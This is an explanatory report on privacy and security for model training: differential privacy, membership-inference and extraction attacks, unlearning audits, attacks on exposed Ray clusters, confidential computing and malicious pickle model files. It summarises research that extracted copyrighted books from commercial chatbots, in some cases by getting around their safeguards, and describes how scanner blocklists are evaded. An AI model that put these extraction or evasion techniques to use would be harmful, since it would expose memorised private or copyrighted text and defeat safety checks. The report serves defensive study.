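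Google's VaultGemma, an open language model with 1 billion parameters, shows how much the unit of privacy matters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Long documents span several sequences, and the sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting as a separate unit. For seven identical sequences, the basic calculation gives ε = 14, which is far too high to meaningfully limit membership inference. The guarantee is therefore strong for a private detail that appears once but weak for one repeated across many web pages, so removing duplicates still matters in private training.

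### The cost in accuracy and computing

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained privately from the start. Sinha and colleagues compared it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, released in 2019. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
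| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Part of the gap comes from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older data and training recipe rather than from differential privacy. The largest loss is in general knowledge, as expected, because differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any single text. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of text generated by the same three models. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2.

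Sinha and colleagues detected no memorisation when they tested VaultGemma on about a million training samples with 50-token prompts. The earlier Gemma models all showed some memorisation. An extraction test can miss memorised text, so this result supports VaultGemma's privacy guarantee but could not replace it.

Private training also takes much more computing. The noise is the same size whether a batch is small or large, so developers use huge batches to dilute it. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement says that the noise also makes training less stable. VaultGemma, which has one billion parameters, trained on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips for 100,000 steps, with batches averaging about 518,000 sequences. It processed roughly 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats. The common rule of 20 tokens per parameter would call for 20 billion, although developers often train small models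 well beyond that.

Private fine-tuning needs far less computing. A developer starts with a model trained on public text and applies differential privacy only to the smaller private dataset. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues' *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a 2026 conference talk from the same research effort, covers this approach. The choice of public text affects the result. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes using part of the privacy budget to find the public mixture that best suits the private data. On emails from the energy company Enron, with protection for each user at ε = 1, this lowered a language model's perplexity by roughly 13% compared with an equal mixture.

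Sinha and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning leaves the original training data unprotected, so calling the resulting model "private" can mislead. For the bank's chatbot, the privacy guarantee would cover its customers' letters but not personal details the supplier's model had already memorised from the web.

### How well the attacks work on large models

Whether the protection justifies its drawbacks depends on how well the attacks work without it. Hayes and colleagues ran the largest test of a strong membership attack on language models. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on samples of web text, and used 128 reference models for each attack. Against models trained for one pass on the standard amount of text, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It did not rise steadily with model size, and was 0.553 for the largest model.

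Of the 1,000 examples that the attack rated most likely to be members of one model's training data, 713 were members, but half of all the examples in the pool were members. If members had made up only 1% of the pool, an example with such a score would have had about a 2.4% chance of being one. A real attacker would also struggle to train 128 copies of a commercial model.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 less compute-intensive attacks on larger models. They used the OLMo 2 family, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, because its developer has published all the training data. The best attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68. One of these compares the model's loss on a text with how much a file-compression program can shrink that text. This attack's AUC was 0.59 on text from the first stage of training and 0.78 on text from the middle stage, where curated maths problems were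 especially easy to detect.

Shi and colleagues matched members and non-members for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. When they dropped the matching, AUCs changed by up to 0.42. Many earlier studies had compared old training text with newer text, so an attack could succeed by recognising when a text was written. *CheckMIABench* (2026) cites a benchmark on which a method that did not use the model at all found 94.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far better than the best attack proposed on that benchmark. High success rates on such benchmarks are therefore not evidence of a leak.

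Fine-tuned models are much more exposed. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) attacked two fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. They reached average AUCs of 0.902 and 0.942 by comparing each model with the version before fine-tuning, but only 0.609 and 0.638 without that earlier version. A firm can keep the earlier version secret if it fine-tunes its own unpublished model, but not if it starts from a public model, which attackers can also download.

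Extraction studies also need a comparison with text from outside the training data. Cooper and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data, but also for about 1.8% of comparable passages from outside it. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore predictable text. Cooper and colleagues also found that extraction can miss memorised text. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave some book passages probabilities high enough to prove memorisation, but too low for an attacker to expect the model to produce them.

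Longer passages are stronger evidence that a model is reproducing its training data. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four commercial systems (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Plain requests worked on Gemini and Grok, but the researchers had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1. The Claude run cost about $120 and the Gemini run $2.44. As expected, they recovered nothing from a novel published after all four models were trained.

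Most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. The researchers used different settings for each system, so the figures cannot be used to rank the systems, and later models may behave differently. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found similar variation across 200 books and 14 models that anyone can download. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 3.1 models had memorised most of several books, but most models had memorised little of some other books. These results are better evidence about repeated text than about private records, because famous novels appear on the web many times, while a customer's letter usually appears once.

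### The dispute over how serious the attacks are

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that most of these attacks achieve less in practice than the research suggests, and that defences that greatly reduce accuracy, such as differential privacy, may often be unnecessary. In his main example, Alice knows a few facts about her neighbour Neil, such as his age and job, and wants to know whether he was in a model's training data. If the data cover only part of the population, a match could be somebody else with the same age and job, so Neil can plausibly deny being included. If the data cover everybody, Alice already knows that Neil is included. She might then try to infer his income, but this works only if all the matching people earn similar amounts.

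The measurements on large pretrained models support Domingo-Ferrer's conclusion, since even the strongest attack on normally trained models stayed below an AUC of 0.7. But the example assumes that Alice knows only a few facts and needs to be certain. Someone with a full copy of Neil's letter or an exact list of his payments is unlikely to confuse him with anyone else, and an insurer might act on a probability. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership can be revealing when everyone in the data has the same disease, and that fine-tuned models are more vulnerable. Jun and No's results show that this last exception can be large.

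Domingo-Ferrer's argument about reconstructing training data is weaker. He compares reconstructing a record to guessing a cryptographic key, which is infeasible once the record contains 64 or more bits of information, and treats prompting a language model as a similar guessing exercise. But Ahmed and colleagues recovered near-exact passages of up to 9,070 words by supplying a novel's opening, without having to guess the text that followed. Domingo-Ferrer also objects that an attacker without the training data cannot tell whether a reconstruction is genuine. Cooper and colleagues' comparison partly solves this problem, although it requires similar text known to be outside the training data.

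Researchers also disagree about less demanding defences. Domingo-Ferrer cites a review he co-wrote, which found that ordinary methods against overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) could balance privacy and accuracy better than differential privacy. An earlier study by Carlini and colleagues found that only differential privacy fully prevented memorisation. Carlini's team planted random sequences in the data and tried to recover them, while the review measured how well a standard membership attack worked on ordinary records. Domingo-Ferrer considers the planted sequences too pessimistic a test because they are outliers. But people whose records are outliers often have the most to lose, such as the only customer in a town who pays a particular clinic.

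Domingo-Ferrer is probably right about text that appears once in a huge dataset and that the model sees once. The argument does not hold for text that appears many times or for small datasets used repeatedly in fine-tuning, and a company's own customer records usually go into such fine-tuning datasets. Such a company should test its model separately for membership inference and extraction, because Hayes and colleagues found no link between the two. Among the training examples their attack had correctly identified, even the easiest to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

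### Deletion requests after training

A customer may ask the bank to delete their data after the model has trained on it. Deleting the records from the database does not change the model's weights. The surest way to remove the data's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without those records, but this could take months for a large language model.

Oualha describes a method called SISA that can reduce the retraining needed to delete a record. Before training, a developer splits the data into separate parts, then trains a small model on each and combines their answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model trained on that record, starting from a checkpoint saved before the record was used. With 20 parts, one request affects a twentieth of the data. Twenty requests spread at random would affect about 13 parts, so the method saves less retraining as requests accumulate.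 Each small model also learns from less data, which can reduce accuracy.

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights instead, for example by training the model to do badly on the deleted records. Some methods are certified, meaning that the unlearned model and one trained without the records satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality. Many others have no guarantee. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested both kinds on images and on Shakespeare's text. They repeatedly trained models, unlearned chosen batches and tried to tell from the result which batches had been in the training data. From their success rate they calculated the lowest ε consistent with the evidence, which was very small for certified methods but often exceeded 50 or 60 for uncertified ones. An audit like this can disprove a claim of deletion, but a low ε may only mean that the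 attack was weak.

Comparing an unlearned model directly with a retrained one can also mislead. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, points out that two models retrained on the same data can differ just because they used different batch sizes, so a strict comparison fails even a properly retrained model. Ribero and colleagues at Google instead tested whether the unlearned model was closer to a retrained model or to the original. They tried simplified versions of approximate unlearning methods, and only training on random labels passed. Nachez, in the trade-press report *Machine unlearning*, notes that Google has not yet validated the test on large language models. The test also requires a retrained model, and a bank that had one could deploy it instead of the unlearned model.

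A customer may also want evidence that the deletion worked. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) evaluates 11 deletion methods for language models on whether they removed the data, preserved other knowledge, hid the deletion from outsiders and gave the provider evidence of it. None met all four criteria. Providing evidence makes the deletion harder to hide, because a visible change in how the model handles the deleted data can reveal to an attacker that the data were once there. An attacker who still has access to the old version can also compare the two models, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work in which such comparisons revealed the deleted records.

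Tiwary and colleagues propose a remedy that improves the scores but leaves the data in the deployed system. They train the unlearned model directly to increase the difference used as evidence, so a high score shows that the provider optimised for it, not necessarily that the information is gone. The original model then drafts each answer, and the system rejects any draft that looks like deleted material. Because the original weights stay in production, anyone who stole them would also get the information the customer had asked the provider to delete.

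## Isolating the training environment and limiting access to it

Deduplication, private training and unlearning limit what people can learn about the training data from a finished model. They don't protect the records themselves, and an intruder who can copy the bank's payment records doesn't need membership inference. The bank therefore also has to control who and what can reach the computers it uses for training.

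### Why training systems are exposed

Hawkins works for X-Force Red, an IBM team that tests clients' systems by attacking them. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins divides a training environment into four connected parts. Data scientists write and run code in notebooks, interactive documents that combine code with its results. The notebooks start training jobs on rented cloud computers. Each job saves its weights in artifact storage, and the best models go into a model registry, a catalogue of versions that the organisation may release.

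Each part needs access to others, and the credentials for that access are often easy to find. Notebooks can contain passwords in plain text. Computers that run training code often hold credentials in environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts. Hawkins points out that these credentials can give access to other training systems or the company's main data stores, so someone who steals one data scientist's login may get much more than that person's work.

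Training also uses a lot of outside software. OWASP notes that some of it, such as libraries for cleaning data, runs only during development. A malicious cleaning library could copy the bank's payment records even though the released fraud model never uses that library. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the American research organisation RAND, also lists unsecured storage and badly configured environments as weaknesses that leave models open to attack.

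Allowing only approved programs to run is a standard defence, but it works poorly in a training environment. A bank can use it on a payment server, which runs the same few programs for months. Data scientists write and run new code every day, so the same rule would stop most of their work.

The computers are valuable to attackers even without the data. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, reports that hackers linked to China ran AI inside cloud systems they had broken into. This gave them free computing power and made their activity harder for outsiders to monitor.

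### Open Ray clusters and stolen keys

The best-documented attacks on training infrastructure involve Ray, an open-source framework that spreads a computing job over a cluster of connected machines. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a campaign that their security company, Oligo, discovered in November 2025 and that may have begun in September 2024. Criminals took over Ray clusters on several continents, mainly to mine cryptocurrency. The owners had left Ray's control interface open to the internet, and Ray accepted jobs without a password from anyone who could reach it.

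Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand when it described an earlier campaign in March 2024. The count overstates the number of victims because Oligo confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised, and others were honeypots (decoys set up to attract attackers).

One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent. A server elsewhere had access to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets from several years of a company's work. The attackers also found a password that gave full control of a database used by a production application. The owners may well have had separate training and production environments, but a password stored in one gave access to the other.

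Ray's developers dispute that the software has a flaw. Ray exists to run the code people send it, and its documentation says owners must enforce security and isolation outside the cluster. Lumelsky and Elbaz reply that many owners don't follow this advice. Because the developers considered the behaviour intentional, they issued no patch, and a fully updated cluster could still be open to attack. The developers have a point about Ray's purpose, but its design meant one wrong network setting was enough to give strangers control of a cluster.

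Three days after Oligo's report, Saglam (2025) announced a built-in login for Ray in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*. Writing for Anyscale, the company behind Ray, Saglam acknowledged that relying on the network alone was "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments". The login uses a secret string as a password and requires Ray 2.52.0 or newer. According to Ray's instructions, it does not encrypt traffic, so someone listening on an insecure network could steal the string. A cluster therefore still needs a private or encrypted network. Red Hat, which sells a platform for running AI programs, now applies network isolation, a login and access rules to every new Ray cluster by default, so owners get these protections even if they have not read the documentation.

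In November 2026, TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* described an attack on the systems that Railway uses to build its customers' software. The attackers stole customers' cloud credentials and keys for paid AI services, then ran up about $740,000 in AI charges. The attack did not involve a training cluster, but it shows what stored keys are worth to thieves. The attackers used a previously unknown flaw, so prompt patching could not have prevented the break-in. Keys that expired quickly or had a low spending limit would have reduced the loss.

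*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes a Microsoft investigation of attacks on AI systems that their owners had left exposed. One target was a gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's applications to several AI models and so tends to hold the keys for all of them. The attackers collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency, as they had on the Ray clusters.

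All these accounts come from security companies or news reports about individual incidents, so they don't show how often attackers break into training systems. They are better evidence of what causes break-ins and damage. Attackers got into the Ray clusters because access had been left open, and the damage depended on what the owners had stored where the attackers could reach it.

### Three ways to arrange training

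A bank that needs real payment data to train a model can raise its development environment to production standards, train the model in production, or build a separate zone for training.

IANS's *Why AI Pushes CISOs to Rethink Production Data Policies* (2025), from a security advisory firm, favours giving AI development the same controls as production rather than weakening the protection of the data. If the bank did this across its development environment, every notebook server would need strong logins, prompt security updates and full logging. Data scientists could keep exploring real records, which helps when they are designing a new model. But the records would be in the same environment as many people who don't need them, such as the programmers of the bank's app. IANS warns that other teams may ask for the same data and then keep them indefinitely. It suggests that a project needs real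 data if it produces a model, but can use synthetic or anonymised data if it produces a process.

A bank can train a model inside production instead of training it in development and then moving it to production, as is usual. Data scientists write the training program in development and test it on invented payments. After a review, the bank copies the program into production, where an automated job trains the model on real payments and saves the weights. Engineers call this promoting code, as opposed to promoting a finished model. It keeps real records out of development and lets reviewers read the training program, which they cannot do with weights.

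Promoting code moves the risk to the live service, where a malicious library in the training program would run near the payment system and a large training job could slow that system down. Data scientists also struggle to fix errors that appear only with real records they cannot see, and each exception the bank grants weakens the arrangement. Promoting code therefore suits the monthly retraining of an established model better than the design of a new one. It also fits badly with ETSI's rule that non-public training data belong only in training and development environments, unless the bank puts a boundary around the training job and treats the area inside as a training environment.

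The third layout has that boundary from the start. Real records enter a restricted training zone from production, reviewed code enters from development, and finished models leave through the release gate. OWASP recommends a separate training area partly so that it can be shielded from the less protected parts of development. An intruder on a programmer's laptop would find code and invented payments but no customer records. But the zone gathers the bank's data and weights in one place, so a break-in there would be serious. The bank must also pay for a third environment, whose expensive processors may sit idle between runs.

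| Layout | What a break-in can expose | Main costs | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development raised to production standards | Real records, through any account or program in development with access to them | Strict controls on all developers, including those who train nothing | Small teams; early exploration |
| Training inside production | Live services and current customers' data, through the training code | Hard to examine errors; competition for computing power | Regular retraining of an established model |
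| Separate training zone | Training data and weights together, but no live services | A third environment; slower transfers and approvals | Sensitive data or valuable weights |

The separate zone is probably justified for the bank, since it holds years of customers' payment records and trains models regularly. A shop that predicts its sales from daily totals could reasonably choose the first layout. *Statement 21*, part of the Australian government's AI standard, similarly requires agencies to match the security of their training and testing infrastructure to the classification of the data. No layout would have protected the Ray clusters if their owners had left the control interface open.

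### Routes into and out of the training zone

The bank can keep raw and prepared data apart within the training zone. Raw records arrive in one area, where a cleaning program removes names, replaces account numbers with codes and writes the result to a second area. The list that links codes to accounts stays in the first area. Training programs read only the second, so a malicious training library would have access to payments but not account numbers. Those payments could still identify some customers, as the earlier example of a shop receipt shows.

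The training zone should have no direct route to live services. If a training job could query the payment database, anyone who took over the job could too. Instead, production can send a file of new payments to the raw-data area every night. A firewall, which controls what connections a network allows, then blocks every connection from the training zone to production. The bank also has to keep production passwords out of the zone, because anyone who breaks in could find them, as the thieves found the database password on the Ray cluster.

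Outbound traffic needs similar limits. A training job has to reach the prepared data, the model registry and a log store, and it can install software from an internal copy of the approved, pinned libraries. The bank can block everything else. Malicious code might still run, but it could not easily send records out or receive new instructions. OpenAI includes outbound-traffic controls among its basic defences against misuse.

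If a job needs an outside connection, the bank can limit its speed. At one megabit per second, the 240-gigabyte archive from the Ray campaign would take about 22 days to copy, which gives security staff time to notice. A 100-megabyte customer list would take only 13 minutes. Speed limits therefore protect large datasets and the weights of large models much better than small files of personal details. To protect those small files, the bank needs to block the connection altogether.

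One barrier can fail, so the zone should have several that don't depend on each other. Suppose each of two barriers has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of both failing that year is 0.01%. But if both barriers rely on the same login server, an attacker who takes over that server gets past both.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes controls designed so that taking over one training program or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges (access rights that remain in force when nobody is using them). The work caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and in August 2026 OpenAI had yet to move many jobs to the stricter environment.

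OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* gives another reason for isolation, which is that models in development may not have finished their safety training. In October 2026, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had barred internet access for training its most advanced models. A bank's fraud model poses no comparable danger because it only returns scores, but a bank that trains an agent to run commands should consider the same precaution.

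### One identity for each job

Network rules limit which machines can connect. To control what a program may do once connected, the bank can give each job its own workload identity with its own access rights. The cleaning job reads raw records and writes prepared ones. The training job reads prepared records and writes a candidate model, and a testing job reads that model and the test records. Since the training job cannot open the test records, a malicious library inside it cannot alter them to make the model look better. If one job behaves suspiciously, the bank can cancel its access without stopping the others, and it can tell from the logs which job did what.

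This works only if the computers isolate the jobs from each other. If two jobs with different identities run on the same machine without isolation, one may be able to read the other's credentials. According to its documentation, Ray is meant to run trusted code. Teams that don't trust each other's code should therefore use separate clusters, even though sharing one would keep the processors busier.

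The credentials should expire quickly. If a training job runs for six hours once a month, keys issued for each run work for only 72 hours a year, or 0.8% of the time, whereas a permanent key always works. A key that a data scientist left in an old notebook would then usually be useless to a thief. Short-lived keys don't stop an intruder who is inside the job while it runs. Runs that last for weeks also need a service that renews the keys, and the bank has to protect that service particularly well because it can grant access to everything.

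Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, government guidance published on 12 November 2026, includes limited permissions and short-lived credentials among its key actions. It is for organisations that test the hacking abilities of AI models and agents, especially where the model can run code or use a network, or where testers have switched off some of its safeguards. It recommends identifying in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, and warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends testing the emergency shutdown so that operators know they can isolate a system or stop a test. The guidance explicitly excludes production environments where agents operate, which need their own rules.

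NHIMG, an industry training site, gives similar advice in more detail. It recommends giving test programs separate accounts, not reusing production identities, and having the system revoke credentials as soon as a run ends. Much of this applies to ordinary training too, because although a fraud model won't misuse its credentials, a malicious library running beside it might.

### Separating duties and deleting copies

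Some misuse comes from people with legitimate access. Separation of duties prevents anyone from completing a sensitive change alone. OWASP recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying the material that shapes an AI agent's behaviour, such as its instructions and the human ratings used to train it. At the bank, one data scientist could write a change to the training program, a colleague could approve it, and a release engineer could deploy the resulting model. A fraudster inside the bank would then need an accomplice or a careless reviewer.

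The rule depends on careful review, and a tired colleague may approve a thousand lines of code without reading them. Teams of two or three people cannot fill every role, but they can still require a second approval for the few changes that matter most, such as new data sources and corrections to labels. Whoever administers the approval system can get around its rules by changing them, so the bank should give that job to someone who doesn't train models.

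Training creates more copies of the data than most people expect. A job may copy the prepared records to a fast local disk, save some of them in temporary files and leave rows of customer payments visible in a notebook's output. IANS recommends deleting real data from the development environment after training, preferably automatically as part of the training process. It argues that model training is less risky than other development work because it needs the data only temporarily, while other teams need test data continuously.

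Suppose the bank trains at the start of every month and each run takes two days. If it deletes the working copy after each run, one extra copy exists for 24 days a year. If it deletes nothing, it has 12 extra copies by December, which together have existed for about 2,370 days, roughly 100 times as long.

Deleting data can make a poisoned model harder to investigate, because repeating a run or finding false records requires the original data. The bank can address this by deleting the working copies and keeping one protected master copy of each version, with its hash. The master copy should have an expiry date. The provenance records, which IANS recommends generating automatically, would still show what data the bank had used.

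### Confidential computing

The controls described so far depend on trusting administrators, and a bank that rents its computers also has to trust the cloud company's staff. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a training program has to decrypt the data in memory, where someone with full control of the machine may be able to read them.

Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data while a program uses them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes its main component, the trusted execution environment, as a dedicated part of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. It can hide the inputs, the program and the outputs from everyone except chosen users. It can also produce a certificate showing that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. Proving which code is running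 is called attestation.

The bank could encrypt its prepared payments and keep the key on its own server. When a rented machine loads the training program into the protected environment, the hardware calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. The bank's server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program its reviewers approved. It sends the decryption key into the protected environment only if the hashes match, so the data stay encrypted if anyone has changed the program. OWASP suggests using such hardware to hide training data and weights even from the bank's own model engineers.

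Attestation could also help to detect tampering in large training runs, which rarely give identical weights when repeated. A certificate that covers the hashes of the program, the data and the finished weights would show, without a second run, that the weights came from that program and data.

Protection can also slow a program down, and Allen and colleagues note that performance varies between kinds of trusted computer. Moving data between chips may cause delay, because the hardware may have to encrypt the data on one chip and decrypt them on the other. A model that answers queries on a single processor moves little data between chips, so it may lose little speed.

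Protection could slow training much more when the work is spread across several processors, because they have to exchange the slopes they have calculated for every weight after each step. If protection made each step take twice as long, a three-week run would take six weeks. The bank's fraud model may fit on one processor, which would avoid most of this exchange. Before committing to protected hardware, the bank can time a short training run with and without the protection.

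Allen and colleagues attach "important provisos" to the protection that such hardware offers. A certificate can show that the approved program ran, but not that the program was safe. If the reviewers approved a malicious library, the hardware would still run it. Similarly, Allen and colleagues say that when a program fetches data from a website, trusted hardware can prove which site the data came from but not whether the data are true. The protected environment would therefore process poisoned payments like any others. The finished model could still reveal memorised records to anyone allowed to query it.

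The hardware may also have flaws. Attestation relies on the secret key built into the chip, so an attacker who extracted that key could forge the proof that a program is running in a protected environment. Someone who can handle the machine has more ways to attempt this than a hacker on the network. That person could be a dishonest employee of the cloud company, one of the people confidential computing is supposed to guard against. A bank that rents machines should treat confidential computing as an additional barrier and still choose a cloud company that strictly controls who can enter its data centres.

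## Checking and signing a model before release

When a training run ends, the bank decides at the release gate whether the new model may replace the one already serving customers. It must also ensure that production runs exactly the files that passed, because a model altered afterwards would not have been checked.

### Nine steps from candidate to release

The table sets out a release gate for the bank's fraud model. A manifest lists each of the model's files with its hash.

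| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze | Weights, settings and supporting files | A read-only folder |
| 2. Hash | The frozen folder | A manifest, and one hash of the manifest itself |
| 3. Record provenance | Hashes of the training data and code; the training job's identity | A signed record linking them to the manifest |
| 4. Scan | The frozen files, on an isolated machine | A list of suspicious contents or actions |
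| 5. Test behaviour | The frozen files; test records the training job could not open; pass marks | A report of accuracy, security and privacy results |
| 6. Approve | The provenance record, scan results and test report | A decision by someone who did not train the model |
| 7. Sign | The manifest and the approval | A signature file |
| 8. Verify when loading | The files in production; the signature; a list of accepted signers and versions | Permission to load, or a refusal and an alarm |
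| 9. Keep a fallback | The release that the new model replaces | A tested copy to return to |

Every report includes the manifest's hash, so the approver can confirm that the scan and the tests covered the same files. If an engineer corrects even one setting after the tests, the hash changes and the model goes back to step 1.

The bank should set the pass marks before it sees any results, and the test set must contain enough fraudulent payments to determine whether a model meets them. If a model catches 80% of 200 fraudulent payments, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 5.5 percentage points. Narrowing it to one point takes about 6,100 fraudulent payments. With a small test set, a model noticeably worse than its predecessor could pass by luck.

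CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing a model as early as possible and again at publication. If the model is signed only at release, an insider could alter the files after training, and the signature would cover the altered files. The bank's training job can sign its output under its own workload identity, and a separate release service can sign after approval. The training job should have no access to the release key, because a malicious library inside the job could use it to sign an unapproved model.

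### Why opening a model file can run a program

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, some of which call Python functions, and the program that loads the file carries them out. In an ordinary model file, these calls rebuild the arrays of weights, but an attacker can use them to start another program or send files to another computer. The attacker's code runs while the file is loading, before the model receives any input, and has the same access as the person or program that opened the file.

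A safetensors file holds a short description of each array, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has no code to run. Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing open models, developed the format because pickle files could run malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the project moved to that foundation in April 2026.

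The next table compares common formats. Every row except the safetensors one follows the analysis in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025).

| Format or loading mode | Can loading run code from the file? | What may have to come separately |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle without restrictions | Yes, by design | Custom model code |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | It restricts pickle to arrays and simple values | The code that defines the model |
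| Safetensors | No, the file holds only numbers and their description | The code that defines the model |
| Keras archive in safe mode | Safe mode should prevent it, but has had flaws | Custom components |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Yes, by design | Usually nothing |
| ONNX | Unlikely, because it allows a limited set of operations | Usually nothing to run the model; it suits further training poorly |
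| XGBoost JSON | No, it saves no executable code | Some settings needed to resume training |

A text-based format can still be dangerous if the loader treats the text as instructions. Keras and Skops, a tool for saving scikit-learn models, both store a model's structure as JSON text. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in Skops and Keras's safe mode, each of which let a file run an attacker's code. In one case, Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting when a user opened an older type of file. Google's security team declined to treat this as a security flaw because it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary. Keras's developers then fixed it in version 3.11.3.

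Weights-only formats don't include the model's code, so the user has to get it elsewhere, and downloading it from a stranger brings back the original risk. The bank can avoid this by combining safetensors weights with code its own staff have reviewed. It can also set the gate to reject all pickle files.

### What scanners miss

Many scanners search a model file for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so an attacker can evade them by using an unlisted function. *PickleBall* (2025) demonstrates this with a pickle file that writes to a location the attacker chooses, through a less obvious part of Python's standard library. ModelScan, which checks files without running them, missed it because the function was not on its list. ModelTracer, which monitors a model as it loads, missed it because it does not count writing a file as malicious.

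Digregorio and colleagues also showed that attacks using the flaws they found in Keras and Skops could get past the scanners on Hugging Face. A clean scan therefore rules out some known attacks but not others, so the bank should still open an outside model only on an isolated machine without useful credentials.

### The MOAT study

In June 2026, largely the same team published *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026), which presents MOAT, a method that looks for an attack's effects instead of its code. MOAT runs a model and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, use the network or start another program. It translates each call into an action and treats any action missing from a list of expected actions as suspicious.

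Each list covers one phase, such as loading or answering inputs, in one framework (a software library for building and running models, such as PyTorch). A short list can serve thousands of models because PyTorch models, unlike ordinary programs, need much the same access to a computer when they load. The researchers built the lists from 600 harmless models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each new action by hand. They finished the lists before testing any malicious models. Together, the five lists contained only 27 different entries.

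In the first test, MOAT detected all 31 proof-of-concept attacks. These exploited ten weaknesses, including one not yet public, so the result supports the claim that MOAT can catch unfamiliar attack methods. But the attacks had only four goals: to run injected code, steal a file, reveal the victim's network address and open remote access. An attack with a less visible effect might be harder to catch.

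For the second test, the team collected 88,789 model files from Hugging Face and excluded 10,815 that needed extra software. MOAT flagged 23 of the remaining 77,974, or about one in 3,400, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Nobody inspected the other 77,951 by hand, so it is unknown how many malicious models MOAT missed. The test also covered only loading and excluded files larger than 16 GiB.

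The third test compared MOAT with other tools on 334 models from an earlier study. The researchers relabelled 21 models from malicious to harmless because those models did not threaten the computer. Eighteen of the 21 only printed a message or did something similar. The table gives the errors under both sets of labels.

| Tool | False alarms, new labels (275 harmless) | Missed, new labels (59 malicious) | False alarms, original labels (254 harmless) | Missed, original labels (80 malicious) |
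|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 (26.2%) |
| ModelScan | 35 (12.7%) | 5 (8.5%) | 16 (6.3%) | 7 (8.8%) |
| ModelTracer | 1 (0.4%) | 17 (28.8%) | 1 (0.4%) | 38 (47.5%) |
| PickleBall | 73 (26.5%) | 0 | 52 (20.5%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | 117 (42.5%) | 0 | 96 (37.8%) | 0 |

MOAT's perfect score depends on the new labels. They make sense for judging whether a model harms the computer, but a bank may reasonably want to reject any model that runs unexplained code, even code that only prints a message. The comparison also penalizes PyTorch's weights-only mode for blocking complete models, which it is designed to do.

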